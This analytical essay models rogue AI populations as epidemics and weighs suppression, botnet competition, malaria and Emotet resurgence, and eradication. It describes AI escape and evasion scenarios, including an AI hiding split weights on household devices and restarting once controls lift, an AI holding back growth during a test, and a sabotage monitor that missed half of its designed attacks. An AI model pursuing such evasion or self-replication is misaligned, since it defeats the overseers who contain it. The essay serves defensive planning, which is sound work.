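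Escapes matter even more if there is a critical size. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, with the daily figures used above, a population between 16 and 463 units shrinks by at most about five units a day on average. Six escapes a day would carry it past 463, although the lineage from any single escape would die out on its own.

If an AI's R is above one, repeated escapes also make it more likely that at least one will persist. According to *Modeling spillover dynamics*, the chance that n initial infections all die out is 1/R^n. With an R of 1.5, a single escaped unit and its copies die out two times in three, but ten escaped units and their copies all die out less than 2% of the time.

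The source of escapes could also grow. Cadotte considers a company whose agents may copy themselves for large jobs, where a small fraction of the copies end up running outside the authorised environment. The escaped copies would decline on their own, but the authorised population grows and keeps producing more of them, so in the long run both populations grow at the same rate. Suppose the authorised population grows by 10% per generation and produces one escape for every 10,000 members, and escaped units have an R of 0.8. The company would then have about one escaped unit for every 3,000 authorised ones, or about 3,300 escaped units if it had 10 million agents. To hold the number of escaped units steady, the escape rate per agent would have to fall as fast as the number of agents rose.

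If anyone can copy an AI's weights, new escapes may never stop. The developer can't recall an open-weight model, and a person with a saved copy can start it again after defenders have shut down every running unit. Stolen weights could circulate the same way. The file is like an animal population that keeps reintroducing a disease, except that somebody or something has to run the file to start a unit. The number of arrivals therefore depends on how many people or AI systems want to launch a rogue AI and have the compute to do it. Removing the file from popular sites might reduce arrivals, but probably not to zero.

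### Competition for the same machines

A rogue AI would have to compete for vulnerable machines, because criminal botnets already hold many of them. Trend Micro's *Worm War* describes malware that removes its competitors from a device and then blocks new ones. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (Griffioen and Doerr, 2020) studies this competition among Mirai and its many descendants.

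A rogue AI that could persist on its own may die out if it has to compete for machines. Suppose the AI has an R of 3 when all machines are free, and a botnet has an R of 5. Suppose also that neither can remove the other from a machine, and that cleaned machines stay vulnerable. The botnet alone would fill four fifths of the machines. With only one machine in five free, each copy of the AI would produce 0.6 new copies on average over its lifetime, so the AI would die out. If the AI could remove the botnet, however, the machines the botnet occupied would still be open to it.

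Removing one botnet frees its machines for rivals. In August 2025 the US authorities charged the alleged operator of a botnet called Rapper Bot and seized its control servers. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the operators of Aisuru, a larger competitor, quickly took over many of the abandoned devices. Another botnet, Kimwolf, split into more than 20 competing botnets after the March 2026 seizure, according to Nokia research cited in Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*.

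Botnets compete only for machines that both can infect, and two large botnets may have few such machines in common. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi, which both close the openings that rivals would use. Over eight months, fewer than 1% of their internet addresses overlapped on any day, and the researchers counted only 611 possible takeovers, probably an overestimate. The two botnets used few of the same exploits. Similarly, a botnet of cameras would hardly affect an AI that needs servers with large GPUs.

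*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, considers creating competition on purpose. It assumes an extreme emergency in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens the survival of government or the well-being of humanity. One option is "digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and fill processing time with useless calculations, leaving less for the AI. Vermeer compares them to cryptojacking malware that spreads by itself but produces no money.

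Vermin would need to break into machines and stay there, and to change themselves fast enough to compete. Vermeer thinks breaking in and staying is realistic, because a rogue AI that had spread so far would show that such abilities exist. He is unsure whether vermin could change fast enough, since a capable AI might remove them or close its machines to them. He would also like a kill switch to use after the crisis, but the AI might discover it and use it first.

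In the epidemic model, vermin that the AI can't remove would have the same effect as vaccination. They would have to occupy two thirds of suitable machines to stop an AI with an R of 3, and 98% to stop one with an R of 50. Patching those machines would protect them equally well against the same attack and leave them usable. But vermin don't wait for owners to act, and a small program could spread faster than an AI that has to copy its weights. However, they would have to fill the powerful servers that the AI would run on, which hospitals, banks and defenders need most.

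Vermeer's other proposal of this kind is a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue AI and delete it. This would raise the rogue AI's loss rate instead of using up compute. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could get. But the hunter would have to stay under human control, and Vermeer worries that the necessary restrictions could make it too weak to win. He considers AI tools more promising than his other options, shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, but still calls the tools highly speculative.

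### The limit on each source of compute

A rogue AI could combine several sources of compute, and closing one might only push it to another. The table gives the main limit on each source. With any of them, cooperation between copies could create a critical size that the population must exceed to grow, and a fixed supply of machines could cap how large it gets.

| How the AI gets compute | What limits the population | Model that fits |
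|---|---|---|
| Breaks in with one exploit | Unpatched machines within reach | SIR if owners patch after cleaning, SIS if they don't; either one with arrivals if new machines have the flaw |
| Breaks in with a series of new exploits | How fast owners patch and defenders remove units | SIRS while machines are scarce, otherwise growth and loss |
| Rents machines | The margin between earnings and rent, and how soon providers close accounts | Growth out of earnings |
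| Buys machines | How long a machine must run to earn back its price | Growth out of earnings, with a higher starting cost |
| Uses leaked keys | How many keys leak and how long each one works | Constant supply |
| Recruits agents that are already running | How many agents each one contacts, and how often operators reset them | SIS, with agents as hosts |
| Is relaunched from copied weights | How often someone launches it, how long units last and how well they spread | Repeated introductions |

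## What happens when suppression is relaxed?

Most limits on a rogue AI population last only as long as somebody maintains them. Providers have to keep checking accounts, owners patching machines, and defenders finding and removing units. Once few units are left, people will ask why they are still paying for this work. If they stop, the outcome depends on which measures they used, because some leave machines protected while others only keep the AI away from machines it could still enter.

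### Suppression preserves susceptible machines

In the running example of 10 million machines, R0 is 3 and infections last ten days. Suppose 10,000 machines are infected when network operators block 80% of the contacts that could spread the infection. The effective reproduction number falls from 3 to 0.6, and infections decline by 4% a day. After 115 days, about 100 infected machines remain and the operators lift the blocks.

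Hardly any machines have become immune, so the effective reproduction number goes straight back to almost 3. Infections again double every three and a half days. The time they take to return to 10,000 is

time suppressed × rate of decline/rate of growth = 115 × 0.04/0.2 = 23 days.

Each month of suppression therefore adds only six days to the recovery. After that, the outbreak infects about 94% of machines, as it would have without the blocks. The operators gain almost five months, which helps only if owners use the time to patch.

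Temporarily suppressing an endemic disease can, for a time, cause more infections than it prevents. Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd (2020), in *After the honeymoon, the divorce*, simulated a million people and an infection with an R0 of 5. A measure that halved transmission for a year kept cases near zero, but a large outbreak began about six months after it ended. At the worst point, total cases since the start of the measure were about 40% higher than they would have been without it. The excess lasted about two years, and in the long run the totals with and without the measure converged.

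This happens because an endemic infection constantly makes people immune, and the measure stopped that while births continued to add susceptible people. In the same model, completely effective measures lasting less than 20 years always produced a temporary excess, typically 20 to 60% at its peak. Vaccination did not produce this excess, because it makes people immune without infecting them.

Computers would behave this way only if owners patched infected machines when they cleaned them. Blocking infections would then also mean that fewer machines get patched. If owners clean machines without patching them, there is no immunity to lose, so infections return to their old level of two thirds of machines and rise no further.

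### How long does protection last?

Relaxing controls after a large outbreak is different if owners have patched the infected machines. In the running example, 94% of machines are then protected and the effective reproduction number is 0.18. Infections can't grow until new vulnerable machines bring the susceptible share back above a third. If owners replace machines every five years on average and all new machines are vulnerable, the protected share after t years is 0.94 × exp(−t/5). It falls to two thirds when

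t = 5 × ln(0.94/0.667) = 1.7 years, or about 21 months.

The delay varies a great deal with the circumstances.

| Situation when controls end | Delay before growth can resume |
|---|---|
| 94% of machines protected, R0 of 3 | 21 months |
| the same, but half of new machines arrive protected | almost 5 years |
| the same, but at least two thirds arrive protected | no return |
| all machines protected, R0 of 50 | 5 weeks |
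| 94% protected, R0 of 50 | none |
| 94% protected, R0 of 3, and a new exploit works on 30% of them | none |
| contacts blocked, but few machines protected | none |
| the AI rents its machines | none |

Growth is slow at first even after the delay ends. If ten machines are infected when the susceptible share passes a third, the number infected takes about another year to reach 10,000. Defenders could see very few infections for more than two and a half years and wrongly conclude that ending the controls had been safe.

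Rented compute never delays regrowth, because closing an account doesn't make any machine immune. The earlier rental population grew by 10.7% a day. At that rate, if account checks had cut it from 10,000 units to 100 and providers then dropped the checks, it would return to 10,000 in about six weeks.

### Malaria after control weakened

Malaria programmes offer a long record of what happens when control lapses. In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) searched the literature for cases in which malaria increased again after control measures had reduced it. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries from the 1930s to the 2000s, some of them very large.

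| Place | Before control | Low point | After control weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | about 100 million cases a year | 100,000 cases in 1965 | 6 million cases in 1976 |
| Sri Lanka | 2.8 million cases in 1946 | 17 cases in 1963 | 538,000 cases in 1969 |
| Zanzibar | 76% of people infected in 1957 | under 5% in 1967 | 54% in 1973, on the island of Unguja |
| Garki, Nigeria | about 50% infected | under 5% | about 50% |

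Observers blamed a weaker control programme, at least in part, for 68 of the 75 resurgences. Just over half of those 68 involved a shortage of money or other resources, and in 17 somebody had deliberately stopped the work. Many resurgences had more than one cause, and observers also cited conditions that favoured transmission, such as migration or new irrigation, in 44 cases and resistance to drugs or insecticides in 24.

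The evidence for these causes is limited. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with a detailed analysis, although weaker programmes were also the suggested cause in 27 of those 45. Because the review looked for resurgences, it can't show how often a country relaxed control without one. Its most encouraging finding is that only four of the 50 programmes on a separate list of those that had eliminated malaria later had a resurgence.

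The main lesson for AI is that a low number of cases does not mean a low capacity to spread. Malaria cases in Sri Lanka could rise from 17 to half a million in six years because the mosquitoes and the climate had not changed. Cohen and colleagues also argue that success undermines itself, because donors and managers lose interest in a disease they no longer see. Foreign donors phased out their support for Thailand's programme in 1970, after the share of positive blood tests had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years, that share had risen to 8%. A company that had not found a rogue unit for a year would be similarly tempted to cut its monitoring budget.

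Rogue AI might return much faster than malaria, which needs mosquitoes and usually took years to recover. An AI population might double in days. Its capacity to spread can also jump when a better model comes out, whereas malaria's changes slowly as a country develops.

Defenders also can't count on reversing the effects of a lapse. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes a rapid resurgence in Uganda after a programme of spraying and bed nets ended, and says that spraying worked again once it resumed. With rogue AI, resuming the old effort might fail because the population could have grown too large. In the earlier example, the population grew 5% a day, so defenders who could remove only 100 units a day could not shrink it once it passed 2,000 units. A population of 1,000 units would pass that size after a lapse of just over two weeks.

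### How Emotet came back

Emotet was a botnet that spread through email attachments and sold access to infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its network of several hundred servers and redirected infected computers to servers run by police, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers in the preceding nine and a half months.

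| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Authorities take over Emotet's servers |
| 25 April 2021 | Police remove Emotet from infected computers through a mass uninstall |
| 14–15 November 2021 | New Emotet infections appear |
| mid-January 2022 | The number of infected computers starts to rise noticeably |
| early March 2022 | The total since November reaches about 130,000 computers in 179 countries |

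The uninstall was unusually thorough. Duncan (2021) reports in *Emotet Returns* seeing no new Emotet until 15 November, only leftover emails in the first weeks. But the file that police sent to infected computers targeted only Emotet. It cut those computers off from Emotet's operators and left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed.

TrickBot, another botnet, was one of Emotet's regular customers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that TrickBot installed the new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020, when security companies disabled 94% of its core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the following 11 months.

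Some of the people involved with Emotet also remained free after the takedown. At the time, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator quoted by CyberScoop reporter Lyngaas said that a takedown's success often depends on detaining the main people behind a botnet for a long time. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites research suggesting that the operators of the Conti ransomware, who had been Emotet customers, did much to bring it back.

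It is unclear how fully Emotet recovered. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted 130,000 computers, about 8% of the earlier 1.6 million, though over a shorter period. Ladutska and colleagues report that within weeks of Emotet's return, its activity was at least half its January 2021 level, but they don't explain exactly what they measured. They conclude that taking down a botnet is easier than keeping it down.

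A rogue AI could return by a similar route if defenders delete its software but miss a backdoor, a stolen password or another intruder on the machine. It might also buy access from a criminal botnet, as Emotet's customers did.

Emotet needed people to rebuild it, however, and its operators spent about two months setting up servers before the number of infected computers rose much. Each surviving copy of a capable AI might have all the skills needed to rebuild the population, so removing 99% of copies could achieve less than arresting most of a gang. But an AI would also have to find enough compute again, whereas Emotet could run on almost any Windows computer.

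### The AI and its surroundings change in the meantime

If suppression lasts for years, the models and machines involved will change. Surviving units could download a newer open-weight model, or somebody could launch one. In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working replicas far more often than Opus 4 did. More compute also comes into use every year. But defenders get better models too, and owners may replace vulnerable machines with safer ones.

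A fixed removal rate can therefore become too low or unnecessarily high. In Crawley and Tanaka's model without cooperation, suppose each unit adds an average of 0.1 units a day and defenders remove 15% of units a day. The table shows what happens if they don't adjust the removal rate.

| Change during suppression | Added per day | Removed per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 15% | shrinks by 5% a day |
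| a better model doubles the success rate | 20% | 15% | grows by 5% a day |
| better defences halve the success rate | 5% | 15% | shrinks by 10% a day |
| both | 10% | 15% | shrinks by 5% a day |

In the second row, the population doubles every two weeks even though defenders are working as hard as before. In the third, the population would still shrink if defenders cut removal to 6% a day, though they might reasonably keep the higher rate to eliminate it sooner.

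If units cooperate, a better model can also make a small population dangerous without adding units. Suppose new escapes keep a population at about 300, below the critical size of 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's main example. If the units switch to the slightly better model considered earlier, the critical size falls to 90, and the population can grow without new escapes.

### Eradicate the AI or hold it down?

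Defenders could remove most controls if they were sure they had eradicated the rogue AI. But Hollingsworth and colleagues note that only smallpox and rinderpest, a cattle disease, have ever been eradicated worldwide. Rogue AI could be even harder to eradicate because, unlike a disease, it can save a copy of itself in a file.

In his May 2026 paper on managing loss-of-control incidents, Gruetzemacher argues that authorities must remove the AI before lifting the measures that contain it, because lifting them earlier "essentially resets the clock". He describes how an AI might prepare by splitting its weights across many household devices and leaving a small program to monitor the news. When the news suggested that controls were ending, the program would reassemble the weights and restart the AI, which would run slowly but with knowledge of how its first attempt failed.

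Nobody has shown an AI doing this, and it would need lasting access to many devices. Still, dormant copies are a serious problem for any plan based on searching for active ones. A stored file makes no network connections and uses no processing time, so monitoring tools have very little to detect.

Even active units may escape repeated searches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of the monitor Anthropic uses to spot sabotage by its own models. The company ran each of 40 simulated attacks past it ten times. The monitor caught eight of them every time and never caught 20. If each check had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, ten checks would miss about one attack in a thousand, but in the test they missed half. These attacks were designed to be hard to spot and did not involve copies on other people's machines, but the results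 show why repeating the same search is a poor substitute for searching in a different way.

Restoring systems from backups can also bring the problem back. A backup may contain old flaws, and one made after the break-in may contain the AI itself. In the running example with 94% of machines protected, restoring 2.8 million of them from backups older than the patch would push the susceptible share above a third. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode", a restricted state for running checks, and stay in it until they have verified that the threat is gone. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but he thinks governments would do so only after a disaster that came close to threatening human existence.

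Prolonged controls can do serious harm. Closing rogue accounts does a provider little harm, but disconnecting networks for days could disrupt food and medical supplies. Gruetzemacher would leave escalating measures against a hostile AI in place until verification is complete, but warns that they do more damage the longer verification takes. Governments would be under pressure to reconnect early, so preparing supplies and back-up systems beforehand also helps to keep them from reconnecting too soon.

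An exercise at the research organisation RAND suggests that officials are not ready for this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which participants advised the US president during a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that AI agents spreading out of control had caused it. Many participants said that existing capabilities would not be enough, and that the agents might already have spread too far for an effective response to be more than barely possible. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis. The scenario assumed extensive spread from the start, so the exercise provides little evidence about how likely such spread is or whether an early response would work.

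The choice between eradicating an AI and holding it down depends partly on how long it would stay away. Suppose eradication costs E once, holding the population down costs H a year, and watching for its return costs M a year. If the AI stays away for T years, eradication is cheaper when

E < (H − M) × T.

If eradication costs $1 billion, suppression $200 million a year and monitoring after eradication $50 million a year, the AI would have to stay away for almost seven years before eradication became less expensive than suppression. That is plausible if defenders have recovered the only stolen copy of a model's weights. If anyone can download the weights, somebody might launch it again within weeks. Defenders would then do better to hold the effective reproduction number below one, which keeps each launch from spreading, than to search for the last unit.

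The formula leaves out the harm that surviving units do and the risk that they become more capable. Both are reasons to eradicate them, especially if the AI is planning to escape suppression. A few dozen simple agents that steal cloud credits are easier to tolerate.

### What to measure before relaxing

The most direct test is to relax controls in one place, such as a single cloud provider, and count the units there. A short pause in controls gives an uncertain answer. Suppose a population starts with 20 units, and each unit has a 15% chance per day of making a copy and a 10% chance of disappearing. After two weeks, such populations would average 40 units, but about a quarter of them would have fewer than 30. About one in ten populations that also started with 20 units but had no underlying growth would have more than 30.

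A longer pause would separate the two cases better but give a growing population more time to spread beyond the test area. A small test can also miss the benefits of cooperation in a larger population. An AI that recognised the pause as a test might avoid growing until it was over, so a lack of growth is weaker evidence of safety than growth is of danger.

Defenders can estimate the effective reproduction number, R, by tracing where new units come from. If the population is steady and R is below one, the share of new units that are introductions (escapes or fresh launches, rather than copies made by existing units) is 1 − R. If 20 of 100 new units are introductions, R is about 0.8. Relaxing removal so that units last twice as long would then raise R to about 1.6 and start an outbreak. R would stay below one only if the average life of a unit rose by less than 25%.

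Defenders therefore need to know how long units last. This is hard to measure because they see the full lifetimes only of units they have found, and the units that last longest are probably the hardest to find. Lifetimes also help defenders decide how long to wait after the last discovery before relaxing suppression. If active units run for 14 days on average before someone finds them, and the chance of discovery is the same every day, a single survivor has a 5% chance of going unnoticed for 42 days. This calculation covers only active units, and no waiting period can rule out a dormant copy.

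Defenders should also test a random sample of newly installed and recently restored machines against the exploits the AI is known to use. They can't tell from a low infection count whether enough machines are protected. After Kimwolf's takedown, the infected television boxes were still open to attack. Hollingsworth and colleagues therefore recommend tracking susceptibility alongside infections, and monitoring both after control ends, because an outbreak may come months or years later.
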